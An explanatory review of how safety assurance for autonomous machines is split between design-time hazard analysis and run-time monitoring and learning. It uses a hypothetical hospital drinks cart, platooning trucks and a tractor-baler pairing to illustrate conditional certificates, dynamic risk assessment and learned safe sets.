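# Dividing safety responsibility between design-time specification and run-time learning in autonomous systems

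## What is fixed before release and what can change in operation

Safety engineers for autonomous machines work out how a robot, vehicle or aircraft could hurt someone, and design it so that this happens rarely enough to be acceptable. They traditionally do most of this work at design time, before release, by analysing the machine, writing requirements and testing against them. At run time, when the machine is in operation, it acts on their decisions but encounters floors, weather and people that their requirements did not describe. Since about 2007, researchers have been studying how much of the safety analysis could move to run time, with the machine itself checking, correcting or adding to it.

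### Basic terms, and a cart with hot drinks

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which Trapp (2015), in *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems*, calls vague. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, use a more precise definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident if it coincides with particular worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A cart rolling too fast to stop is in a hazardous state even in an empty corridor, although it harms someone only if they step out in front of it.

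A safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, to keep a risk acceptable. For airliners, a standard limit for catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, shows how such a figure can be derived. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If ten systems have ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions each, and none of the hundred should occur in the life of the fleet, each condition can be allowed a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Rushby adds that engineers can measure software failure rates directly only down to about 10⁻³, so most of the confidence must come from something other than testing.

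The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions, such as places, speeds and weather, for which engineers designed and assessed a system. A safety case is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them, and traces the idea to British inquiries into petrochemical disasters.

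Now take an invented hospital cart that carries hot drinks past patients, visitors and staff. Its operational design domain is level indoor corridors at up to 1.0 m/s. Its requirement is to stop within 1.0 m of the point where it detects a person ahead. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. With v = 1.0 m/s, t = 0.5 s and a = 1.0 m/s², the cart rolls 0.5 m before braking and another 0.5 m while braking, which makes exactly 1.0 m. There is no margin. If a wet floor cuts the deceleration to 0.8 m/s², the distance grows to 1.125 m and the cart breaks its requirement although no part has failed. The requirement also hides an assumption about people. A full stop takes 1.5 s, and someone walking towards the cart at 1.0 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time, so a 1.0 m limit protects a person who stands still better than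 one who keeps coming.

### Four methods for finding hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team lists the ways each component could fail and traces the effects. The team often scores each failure from 1 to 10 for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to set priorities. FMEA would identify brake pad wear on the cart, but it handles combinations of failures badly.

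Fault tree analysis works backward from one undesired event, which the analysts must already know, through AND and OR gates to the combinations of causes that would produce it. Suppose the cart fails to stop if the brake fails, or if the camera and the bumper sensor both miss the person. If these causes are independent, the probability of failing to stop is 1 − (1 − p_brake)(1 − p_camera · p_bumper), where each p is an estimate made before release.

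The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) came out of the chemical industry in the 1960s and 1970s. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late" to each intended function and works out what each deviation would cause. In Trapp's example of a car's brakes, the deviations are no braking, too much braking, too little braking and even acceleration.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson developed, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts identify losses and hazards, then draw the system as a set of control loops. They look for commands that are dangerous when given, withheld, mistimed or held too long, and write scenarios for how each could come about. *What is STPA?* (Leveson, 2013) reports that the method finds more causes than older techniques do, many of which involve no component failure. One example would be a cart that correctly obeys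 a "resume" command while a nurse is bending down in front of it.

### The assumption that the list is complete

The four methods differ in where they start and in what they count as a cause, but Rushby points out that such hazard analyses are all approximate searches through the circumstances a system could meet. Nobody can examine every circumstance, so analysts group them. The group "too fast for the free distance ahead", for example, covers any number of corridors. The methods therefore share the assumption that engineers can identify groups of situations that together include every dangerous one, without having to list each situation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) splits the traditional logic into two conditions, that the system behaves as specified and that people have analysed all its hazards.

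In a confined setting, it is reasonable to assume that the situations a vehicle will meet can be listed before release. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) applies four guide words to a driverless vehicle in a depot and identifies eight hazards. It rates the resulting events for two speed ranges, under 10 mph and 10 to 25 mph, and for two kinds of traffic, with human access to the vehicle's zones either restricted or unrestricted. The analysis uses these four combinations to represent all operating conditions in the yard.

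Open environments make it difficult to specify everything before release. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes how developers often make the "closed-world assumption" that training, testing and operational data all come from the same distribution, whereas a system in the open world faces novel inputs in an environment that its designers may have specified only in part. The usual solution is to restrict the system to a narrow operational design domain, and *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) finds that most deployed autonomous systems still operate under substantial constraints of this kind. This works, but the domain must be specified well. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2024 expert seminar whose participants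 named poor specification and inconsistency of these domains in industry as a critical issue.

Machine learning weakens both conditions. Engineers cannot fully trace a trained network's behaviour back to a specification, and the network produces a decision even in situations that nobody foresaw. Troubitsyna and colleagues call verifying such decisions an unsolved challenge. Learning after release adds a further problem. The roboticist Alan Winfield points out in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that certification is based on the assumption that a system never changes, so learning invalidates the certificate.

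When systems cooperate, even the boundary of the system being analysed is not fixed. Trapp gives the example of cars that connect as they approach a crossroads and jointly decide who has right of way. Their makers cannot know at design time which cars will meet, and no integrator checks the combination. Schneider points out more generally in *Safety in Open Systems* that established methods and standards depend on complete knowledge of systems and their contexts.

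*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) locates the root of the problem in the open context and treats machine learning as only one contributor. Two aircraft incidents that Rushby recounts fit that view, since both involved conventional software. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly because its air data unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, while the restart procedure allowed for at most one. In 1997 the displays of an American Airlines Airbus A300 went blank because the software treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible and reset a data bus. The roll was real, and the pilots were trying to recover from it. The designers had included the reset as a countermeasure, but they had not imagined this situation, and the reset made it worse.

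### How the idea of run-time assurance began

Rushby's 2007 proposal began with the problem of configuring an airliner's shared computers. The configuration data could run to 50,000 lines, and so many configurations were possible that testing them all beforehand was very difficult. But a given system might configure itself only once, at installation. If a program could check that configuration against the requirements before it went live, the check would keep much of the character of certification and would have to cover only one case. Rushby called this just-in-time certification and extended it to systems that assemble or synthesise their behaviour as they run. He let only automated calculations move into operation and kept human judgements at design time.

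Rushby also argued that run-time analysis might be more credible than design-time analysis. An analyst at design time must anticipate every future state, whereas a machine in operation need only consider the states it can reach from its current one, perhaps only for a short while ahead. For the cart, that means the next couple of seconds in this corridor. The argument holds only as far as the model is adequate, and Rushby accepts that people must still analyse the models, or the methods of constructing them, at design time. If the model leaves out the cups, for example, the run-time analysis will approve a swerve that empties them.

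Rushby is more cautious in the 2008 paper, where he states that run-time methods should not replace assurance before deployment and gives them a narrower role. He writes an assurance argument as A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, meaning that system S satisfies requirement R under assumptions A₁ to Aₙ. Once engineers have written down the assumptions, a monitor can check some of them. For example, a cart could check at every stop that its brakes deliver at least 1.0 m/s². Other assumptions are hard to monitor because a system cannot always tell which of its components are faulty. Rushby includes here the assumption that at most one of the 777's accelerometers is faulty.

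In 2013 Trapp, Daniel Schneider and Peter Liggesmeyer turned these ideas into a safety roadmap for cyber-physical systems, which are computer-controlled machines that connect to one another and adapt as they run. They proposed a framework for doing parts of safety assurance during operation. Trapp's 2015 thesis adds a rule of thumb that human experts should keep as much of the work as possible and the machine should take on only the necessary minimum. He therefore started with a modest step, conditional certificates, in which people approve the guarantees in advance and the system checks only whether their conditions hold.

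### Three depths of change

What a machine can change at run time depends on its hazard model, a machine-readable record of hazards and their causes, likelihoods, severities and countermeasures. The machine uses this record to judge risk. Changes to how it uses or edits the record fall into three levels of depth.

The shallowest change in operation is a choice among cases that people have already analysed. The cart's designers might verify two speeds, 1.0 m/s for dry floors and 0.9 m/s for floors where braking drops to 0.8 m/s², and let a floor sensor select between them. At the lower speed the cart stops in about 0.96 m on the wet floor and sooner on a dry one. Diemert and Weber would class the slower setting as Type I, since it is safe in all the conditions considered, and the faster one as Type II, since the system must confirm the conditions before using it. (Their Type 0 covers adaptations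 that do not affect safety functions.) *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a more elaborate version, which turns a hazard analysis and fault trees into a Bayesian network, a graph of causes with probabilities attached, and feeds it live observations while a car parks itself. The observations update the safety estimate but do not change the network's structure.

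Re-estimating goes further because it changes the stored numbers. The cart logs its stops, and when these show that a ward's new vinyl floor gives a deceleration of only 0.8 m/s², it slows down there. The hazard is still the one the designers listed. Underestimating the deceleration makes the cart late, but if it wrongly learned a value of 1.2 m/s², it would compute a permissible speed of about 1.06 m/s, a 6% increase, and overrun its limit.

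The deepest change is adding a hazard. Suppose the designers listed only collisions, and the cart's records then show that hard braking spills hot liquid onto people beside it. Gentler braking would prevent the spill but lengthen the stop. If braking must stay at or below 0.6 m/s² to avoid spills, the cart can meet the 1.0 m limit only at speeds up to about 0.83 m/s. Trapp expected regulators to be least willing to accept this kind of change, since a new hazard calls for a new safety goal with its own argument and evidence. In 2015 he found no significant research results to support it, and progress has been slow since. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) concludes that systems of this kind have rarely considered estimated risk in their run-time decisions, let alone revised the list of risks.

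A system's hazard model can change deeply without a deep change in its behaviour. Diemert and Weber reserve Type III for systems whose options nobody could define or show to be safe at design time. The cart that discovers spilling need not be Type III, because it can respond by choosing a slower speed that its designers have already verified. A tested response to a newly discovered hazard is much easier to defend than an improvised one.

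Before release, the cart's designers could fix the 1.0 m limit, the stopping formula, the speed ceiling, how severe they consider a scald, and the plain stop used as a fallback. They could also fix the update rule, which governs how the hazard model may change. In operation, the cart could learn its deceleration for each floor and load, its actual braking delay, and how often people step out of which doors. It should not be able to change the limit, because a cart that can relax 1.0 m to 1.2 m can always pass its own test. Whether it may add hazards to the model is contested. This division assigns safety tasks to components but does not determine who is accountable if a patient is scalded.

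### Learning on the machine and learning across the fleet

A cart can learn the same thing about the vinyl floor in two ways. In online learning, the cart changes its own model during operation. In fleet learning, the developer collects data from many carts, changes the software at its own site and sends back a new version. Trapp calls a system adaptable if a person can easily modify it and adaptive if it modifies itself. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) makes a corresponding distinction in assurance, with separate stages for design time, run time and later updates ("evolution-time").

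With online learning, the cart can slow down the same afternoon, but the new speed takes effect before any engineer has reviewed it. With fleet learning, engineers can repeat the braking tests first, and the update then benefits every cart in every hospital, including those that have never driven on that floor. Until the new version arrives, though, all the carts keep crossing that floor at 1.0 m/s. Winfield's objection applies fully only to online learning, because between updates a fleet runs a fixed version that someone can assess.

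## Using the design-time hazard analysis during operation

In the most limited form of run-time change, the system only chooses among cases that engineers have already analysed, so the hazard analysis stays the same. This mainly improves performance, because engineers who cannot know the conditions in advance must otherwise design for the worst ones. Without a floor sensor, for example, the cart would have to cross every dry corridor at its wet-floor speed. The approach assumes that designers can foresee every state the system may enter and that only its current state is unknown, as Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues state in *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*.

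### Conditional safety certificates

The conditional certificates that Trapp proposed as a modest first step are now called ConSerts. In a 2013 journal article, Schneider and Trapp showed how to specify them, turn them into run-time models and evaluate them. A ConSert is a set of machine-readable if-then statements. Safety experts or an authorised body issue it after checking the argument by hand, as they would for an ordinary certificate.

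A guarantee in a ConSert is a safety property that the system offers to others, for example that its reported speed is wrong by at most 2 km/h. A demand is a property that the system needs from another system. Run-time evidence covers the remaining conditions to check during operation, such as whether a sensor is healthy. AND and OR gates connect the demands and the evidence to each guarantee.

*Overture*, a handbook from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute where Schneider works, explains how engineers derive these elements from a safety case. They turn the top-level claim into a guarantee. At the ends of the argument's branches, they turn conditions on other systems into demands, and facts that they can establish only in operation into run-time evidence. They use an AND gate where an argument needs all of its supports and an OR gate where any one of them is enough.

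When systems first meet, software uses their ConSerts to compare each demand with the guarantees offered, by type and range of values. A demand for a speed error of at most 2 km/h matches a guarantee of 0 to 2 km/h but not one of 0 to 4 km/h. While the systems work together, a monitor on each one keeps sampling the evidence, takes a majority vote over recent samples, and sends out the guarantees that currently hold. Engineers compile the gates into program code beforehand, so the inputs can change the result but not the structure of the gates. Fraunhofer IESE puts the code at about 150 lines plus ten for each element, which is short enough for people to review.

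### The tractor and the baler

A common standard lets a round baler set the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, even if the two come from different manufacturers. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) works through this case from the position of the baler's manufacturer, which knows the tractor's interface but not how safe the functions behind it are.

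The manufacturer's engineers start with hazards of the whole job, such as the tractor accelerating or steering unexpectedly during baling. They deal with causes inside the baler by ordinary safety engineering, and they turn causes in the tractor or another firm's sensor into demands and run-time evidence.

During operation, the evaluation runs from the bottom up. The devices at the leaves of the hierarchy, which might include a GPS receiver, determine their own guarantees and pass them upward. Each system above them checks its demands against the guarantees it receives, then determines its own. The baling application at the root can then determine which guarantees hold for the whole job and set a maximum speed to match.

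Combining safe machines does not guarantee a safe system, and neither the tractor nor the sensor has a model of the whole job. Schneider and colleagues therefore have one system orchestrate the others and make it responsible for the safety of the cooperation while it lasts. Here that is the baling application "and thus the application manufacturer". The quoted phrase combines two senses of responsibility: the task of checking guarantees, which software can perform, and accountability for an injury, which only the manufacturer can bear. The example assumes that agricultural manufacturers have agreed on this convention, and it does not settle who would be accountable if the tractor had sent a false guarantee.

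*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) has a second example, in which the responsible system is chosen for a technical reason. Two trucks drive close together to save fuel, with a human driving the leader and software controlling the follower's speed. The paper gives the follower overall responsibility for safety, mainly because it alone can bring the pair to a safe state if the radio link fails.

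The following truck can guarantee a small gap if three conditions hold: the communication delay is under 300 ms, its own speed measurement is healthy, and the lead truck guarantees a speed error of at most 2 km/h. The lead truck can give that guarantee only while two independent speed measurements work, one from the wheels and one from the engine. If the wheel measurement fails, the lead truck can only guarantee an error of at most 4 km/h, and the following truck falls back to a larger gap. If the engine measurement fails as well, the trucks stop platooning.

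An error in the leader's reported speed affects how large the gap must be. When the follower computes the gap, it may subtract the leader's braking distance, v²/(2a), from its own stopping distance. Suppose the leader reports 80 km/h and can brake at no more than 9.81 m/s², the limit Reich and colleagues use as an example. Its braking distance is then 25.2 m. If its true speed could be as low as 78 km/h, the follower can count on only 23.9 m, so the gap must grow by about 1.2 m. With an error of 4 km/h, it must grow by about 2.5 m.

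### Capability and risk

ConSerts use yes-or-no conditions, but a sensor reading is often only probably right. Kabir and colleagues replace the gates with a Bayesian network for a similar pair of vehicles. In their example, the network assigns a probability of 53% to the state in which distance and speed are both fine, 7% to states in which the follower is too close, and 26% to the state in which the follower cannot verify its situation. Most of the remaining probability is for speeding at a safe distance. Their rule selects the most probable state, so the follower continues as before. This rule is weak for a safety decision because it ignores how bad the other states would be. They suggest choosing the more dangerous state only when two states are about equally probable.

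A better decision needs an estimate of the danger as well as of the machine's condition, and Schneider and colleagues separate the two in what they call dynamic risk management. It is a loop. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans how to stay safe with the best performance, and carries out the plan. The analysis has two parts:

- Capability assessment determines what the system and its partners can currently guarantee. For the cart, this would include how hard it can brake and how far its camera can see.
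- Risk assessment determines how dangerous an action or a fault would be in the present situation. Weak brakes matter less in an empty corridor than outside a busy ward.

ConSerts are part of capability assessment. For risk assessment, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE first rated possible collisions by their severity and by how well the vehicle could still control the situation. Those ratings had to apply everywhere, so they left out road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and how road users react to one another. SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) includes these features in a Bayesian network. The network uses what the vehicle currently perceives to assign a risk class to a particular unsafe behaviour, and the vehicle can adjust its safety settings accordingly.

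On the cart, such a network might contain a node for whether a door ahead is open. Suppose someone steps out on 10% of passes when the door is open and 1% when it is closed, and the camera image gives a 70% probability that the door is open. The probability of someone stepping out is then 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.073, and the cart can slow down based on this figure without being certain that the door is open.

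The developers of SINADRA have built a proof of concept and applied the method in a logistics system with mobile robots. Schneider and colleagues think engineers can easily build capability assessment to a high safety standard because its logic is simple. But risk assessment may need AI-based models, and they call it an open question whether safety measures for such models can be as effective as those for conventional software. They therefore keep a simple, conventional layer of protection underneath, which is responsible for safety if the risk estimate is wrong.

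### From a bow-tie diagram to a collision rate

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) calculates how often to expect a collision given the current sensor readings. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, a common way of drawing a hazard analysis. The diagram shows threats on the left, the loss of control over the hazard (the "top event") in the middle, and the consequences on the right, with barriers between them that can stop the sequence.

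In the main example, a neural network drives a simulated car through a city. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path. The top event is approaching one of them too fast, and the consequence is a collision. The neural network, which should slow the car in time, is the barrier before the top event, and automatic emergency braking is the barrier after it.

The diagram becomes a formula once every threat has a rate and every barrier a probability of working. Both can depend on the state s, which comprises known faults, conditions such as rain, and the outputs of monitors:

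R(top | s) = Σₜ R(t | s) · Πᵢ [1 − P(bᵢ | s)]

R(collision | s) = R(top | s) · Πⱼ [1 − P(bⱼ | s)]

Here R is a rate and P(b | s) is the probability that barrier b works in state s. The first line multiplies the rate of each threat t by the failure probabilities of the barriers against it and adds up the results. The second does the same for the barriers between the top event and the collision. The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently once the state is known. The diagram describes only simple chains of events, which Hartsell and colleagues consider sufficient for many common hazards.

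They estimated the barrier probabilities in simulation, with one threat at a time. If a barrier failed in k of n runs under a given condition, they estimated its failure probability under that condition as (k + 1)/(n + 2). They used 300 runs for the network's response to a vehicle ahead. Even with no failures, the estimate would be 1/302, or about 0.3%, so this method cannot show failure rates nearly as low as aviation requires.

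The team tested the estimated collision rates in 46 scenes with different amounts of cloud, rain and standing water, and added glare, blurred images and blocked cameras. They compared the estimates with 608 simulated outcomes. The estimates rose and fell with the observed collisions, but were too high at rates above about one collision per minute.

They also compared the changing estimate with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over all outcomes. The log-likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the observations, was −709.8 for the changing estimate and −740.7 for the fixed one. They call the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. The ratio itself is about 3 × 10¹³, which means that the changing estimate made each of the 608 outcomes about 5% more probable on average. The fixed rate had an advantage because the team computed it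 from the same collisions used to test it.

This is good evidence that sensor readings can improve a risk estimate, at least in simulation, but it provides little evidence about rare accidents. The car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute, far too many for release, and Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a more refined system would crash mainly in rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling seldom produces. The monitors that supply the inputs also slowed the system, lengthening each processing cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, although the risk calculation itself took only 0.3 ms.

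A second trial used a simulated underwater vehicle. When one thruster weakened, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the software redistributed the thrust. The team had not yet checked these estimates against large numbers of runs.

### A bow-tie for the cart

The same calculation works for the hospital cart. Suppose people step into its path twice per hour of driving. The first barrier is the camera, which should make the cart slow down in time. If the camera fails, the cart is too fast for the free distance ahead, which is the top event. The second barrier is an emergency brake that the bumper sensor triggers. If the brake fails too, the cart hits the person. All the numbers below are invented.

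| Conditions | People stepping out, per hour | Camera barrier fails | Emergency brake fails | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, good view, 1.0 m/s | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Wet floor, poor view, 1.0 m/s | 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Wet floor, poor view, 0.5 m/s | 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |

On a dry floor with a good view, the cart would hit someone about once in 2,500 hours. On a wet floor with a poor view, it would hit someone about once in 50 hours, even though neither barrier has become much worse. If the designers have set a limit of 0.001 collisions per hour, the cart exceeds it in the second row and must reduce the risk. Slowing to 0.5 m/s is enough.

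The result depends heavily on the assumption that the camera and the emergency brake fail independently. Suppose splashed water covers both the camera and the bumper sensor, so the emergency brake fails in half the cases where the camera has failed. The true rate at 1.0 m/s is then 2 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.1, or one collision every ten hours. The cart would still calculate 0.02 unless its designers had thought of splashed water and included it in the state.

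### Deciding what to monitor, and where

All these methods need the right readings, and a hazard analysis can help engineers choose them. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) turned each cause in their STPA scenarios for a simulated emergency braking system into a rule that a monitor could check, and placed the monitor where that cause would first appear.

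In one scenario, the braking controller brakes but fails to update its status signal to the speed controller, which keeps accelerating while the car brakes. When the team injected this fault, the distance to the object ahead fell to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m.

Only the monitor at the braking controller could detect the fault, and it raised the alarm well before the distance became unsafe. It checked that the status was not zero while the car was decelerating strongly. The monitor at the speed controller checked that the throttle closes when the status is not zero, and that rule was never violated because the status stayed at zero. The network monitor checked for delays, but the wrong message arrived on time.

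In the other scenario, an attacker's messages delayed data on the car's internal network. This time the network monitor triggered first, and a monitor at the braking controller detected the consequences later. A monitor's placement therefore affects both whether it catches a fault and how much time remains to respond. However, the study tested only two scenarios and took both the faults and the monitors from the same analysis, so it shows only that the monitors can catch faults the analysts had thought of.

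### When the selection itself goes wrong

Diemert and Weber list several other methods that combine design-time analysis with run-time evaluation. One feeds sensor data into fault trees to estimate a system's probability of failure, another uses FMEA results to test the system during operation, and a third stores HAZOP deviations and uses them to evaluate new configurations. They object that most of these methods are designed to find hazards in the machine's ordinary functions, on the assumption that the software correctly selects new configurations.

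That software can cause accidents too. If the cart's floor reading is a few seconds old, the cart may enter a wet corridor with its dry-floor setting and overrun its stopping limit.

Diemert and Weber extended STPA to cover such errors and tried it on three published systems. For a water heater that selects its control settings to suit current conditions, they found one hazard, excessive temperature, and eight unsafe commands that could lead to it. In one of these, the software detects a change in water flow too late and picks the wrong settings. For an underwater vehicle, they found 45 unsafe commands. Analysts still carry out the extended method entirely at design time, and Diemert and Weber have not tested whether it finds more than ordinary STPA.

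Few self-adaptive systems use risk estimates in this way. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* reports that most methods choose a new configuration by its expected benefit, such as faster service or more accurate measurements, and that some also weigh the cost of switching. It gives only one example in which risk guides decisions during operation, a method for dispatching ambulances that monitors how often obstacles occur, works out their effect on the system's goals and switches countermeasures when necessary. The review does not discuss ReSonAte, so it probably somewhat understates the use of risk estimates, but the methods in this section are still mostly prototypes and worked examples.

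### Cases that the analysis left out

Schneider and colleagues describe ConSerts as dividing the unknown context into "a series of foreseen variants". The machine therefore has no variant to select for a case that nobody foresaw.

An unforeseen event may do no harm if it makes a piece of evidence fail, because the guarantee then lapses and the machine falls back to something more cautious. The two trucks would stop platooning if their radio link became too slow, whether or not anyone had predicted the cause. The danger arises when all the evidence still holds. For example, the cart's brakes, camera and floor sensor can all be working properly while hot tea spills over a patient.

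The bow-tie contains only collisions, so a hard stop that scalds someone counts as a success for the emergency brake. A stronger brake would lower the calculated risk, even though harder stops could scald more people. Hartsell and colleagues propose to keep improving the barrier probabilities with data from operation, which would make the collision rate more accurate but would not add scalds to the diagram.

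## Re-estimating known hazards from experience

Suppose the hospital cart's log shows that on a wet ward floor it brakes at only 0.5 m/s², half of what its designers assumed. From 1.0 m/s it would roll 0.5 m before the brakes act and another 1.0 m while braking, so it would need 1.5 m to stop. The requirement still allows only 1.0 m. The cart therefore solves

0.5·v + v²/(2 × 0.5) = 1.0

and slows to about 0.78 m/s. The requirement, the stopping formula and the list of hazards are the same as on the day of release. One stored number has changed, and the cart's behaviour has changed with it.

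If the cart's model wrongly uses 0.8 m/s² for the same floor, the cart drives at 0.93 m/s and needs 1.32 m to stop. If the model uses 0.4 m/s², the cart drives at 0.72 m/s and only loses about six seconds over 50 m. The cart should therefore plan with a value near the low end of what its measurements allow. If its measured stops average 0.5 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.05, a value two standard deviations below the average is 0.4 m/s².

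### Updating the rate of an event

The cart can measure its deceleration at every stop, but incidents are much rarer. Bayesian updating combines the cart's few observations with what the designers believed before release. The designers express their belief as a prior distribution over the unknown incident rate, and updating it with the observations gives a posterior distribution.

For events spread over time, engineers commonly combine a gamma prior with a Poisson model of the counts. If the prior is worth α events in β hours, and the cart then records k events in T hours, the expected rate is

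(α + k)/(β + T)

In the earlier bow-tie calculation, people stepped into the cart's path twice an hour. Suppose the designers give that figure the weight of two hours' driving, so that α = 4 and β = 2. A busy ward then produces 30 such events in 10 hours, and the estimate rises to 34/12, or about 2.8 an hour. At 0.5 m/s on a wet floor with a poor view, the calculated collision rate rises from 0.0008 to 0.0011 an hour, which exceeds the designers' limit of 0.001. The cart has to slow down further, although its bow-tie diagram has not changed.

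For events that either happen or don't on each trial, such as a barrier failing, the usual choice is a beta prior with a binomial model. A prior equivalent to α failures and β successes gives an expected failure probability of (α + k)/(α + β + n) after k failures in n trials. Hartsell and colleagues used this formula with α = β = 1 for the barriers in their simulations.

A single rate for all conditions can hide a serious weakness. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested an object detector on driving images and kept a separate beta estimate of the detection rate for each combination of weather and time of day. The detector found 65% of about 24,650 people across all conditions. In fog at dawn or dusk it found only 5 of 22, which gave an estimate of 25% with a wide margin of uncertainty.

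Their method also splits each observation among the possible situations when the machine's situation is uncertain. If the cart's sensors indicate an 80% probability of a wet floor, a failure would add 0.8 to the wet-floor count and 0.2 to the dry-floor count.

Each separate record contains fewer observations, so the prior matters more. Replacing a pessimistic prior with an optimistic one changed the fog estimate from 22% to 28%, while the estimate for clear days, based on 4,242 people, hardly changed. The test also used images in which annotators had already marked the people. A cart in operation has no such labels, and a person it never detected may not appear in its log.

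### Learning the physics with Gaussian processes

A floor's grip varies from place to place, and the cart has braked at only some of those places. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a best estimate of the grip at every place, along with a standard deviation that is small near past measurements and large far from them. Its central assumption is a covariance function, which sets how closely the grip at two places is related.

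In the simplest case the cart makes one exact measurement y. Suppose the prior estimate is m everywhere, with standard deviation s. At another place, whose value has correlation ρ with the measured one, the model then gives

estimate = m + ρ(y − m)

standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²)

Let m = 0.8 m/s² and s = 0.15 m/s², with a correlation of 0.9 at a distance of 1 m and 0.1 at 10 m. The cart plans with the lower end of the 95% interval, which is 1.96 standard deviations below the estimate.

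| Place | Estimate (m/s²) | Lower end (m/s²) | Permitted speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, before the first stop | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| 1 m from a stop at 1.0 m/s² | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 10 m from the same stop | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 1 m from a stop at 0.5 m/s² | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The safe set contains the states (here, combinations of place and speed) from which the cart can still meet its requirement. One good stop enlarges the set nearby but has little effect further away, while one bad stop shrinks it. The result depends on the assumed correlation, however. If the true deceleration in a puddle 1 m from the good stop is 0.5 m/s², the cart arrives there at 0.95 m/s and needs 1.37 m to stop.

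### Experiments with learned safe sets

Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, applied this idea to a small quadrotor that had to stay between the floor and a height of 2.8 m. They treated all forces missing from their simple flight model as an unknown disturbance. A Gaussian process learned this disturbance from the difference between measured and predicted acceleration, and gave a 95% interval for it at each combination of height and vertical speed. From these intervals, the software computed a safe set, the states from which the quadrotor could stay within its height limits under any disturbance in the intervals. (The next section, on predicting harm, covers this calculation, called reachability analysis.) Wider intervals give a smaller safe set. Inside the set, a learning controller could take any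 action, and at the edge the software switched to a precomputed safe action.

The quadrotor started with a cautious disturbance interval of ±1.5 m/s² everywhere. After 10 seconds of flight, the software computed a new safe set from the data, which was too large because the model had too little data. As a second safeguard, the software kept checking between updates how probable it was, given the latest measurements, that the true disturbance lay inside the interval. When this probability fell too low, the safe action took over even inside the safe set and kept the quadrotor from hitting the ground. A model based on 20 seconds of data then gave a safe set larger than the initial one but smaller than the second.

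In another test, the team switched on an unmodeled fan near the floor. The quadrotor stayed out of the disturbed air with the check running, but hit the ground repeatedly without it. This is good evidence that a learned safe set needs continuous checking, but it comes from a few flights in a laboratory with motion-capture cameras. The check also covered only the quadrotor's current state, because checking a whole boundary was too slow.

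In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) let the algorithm choose where to collect data. Their safe set is a region from which the controller always brings the system back to a goal state. They prove this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that must fall at every step. Since the model is uncertain, even the upper confidence bound on the function's next value must lie below its current value. The algorithm then tries the action with the most uncertain result among those whose worst plausible result stays inside the region. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty, so the region can grow.

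They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright, starting from a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the region had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen. The proof requires a controller that is already safe near the goal, dynamics that do not change abruptly from one state to the next, and confidence intervals that contain the true values. In the experiment, the team used narrower intervals than the theory prescribes. These intervals hold for each state separately but not for all states together.

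Recent work has improved the calculation and applied learning outside the laboratory. *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (2025) describes a controller that draws many possible dynamics from the Gaussian process and plans one sequence of actions that satisfies the constraints under all of them. The method provides safety guarantees with a finite number of draws. The cart's controller could, for example, generate 100 possible floors that fit the logged stops and choose a speed at which the cart would stop in time on all of them.

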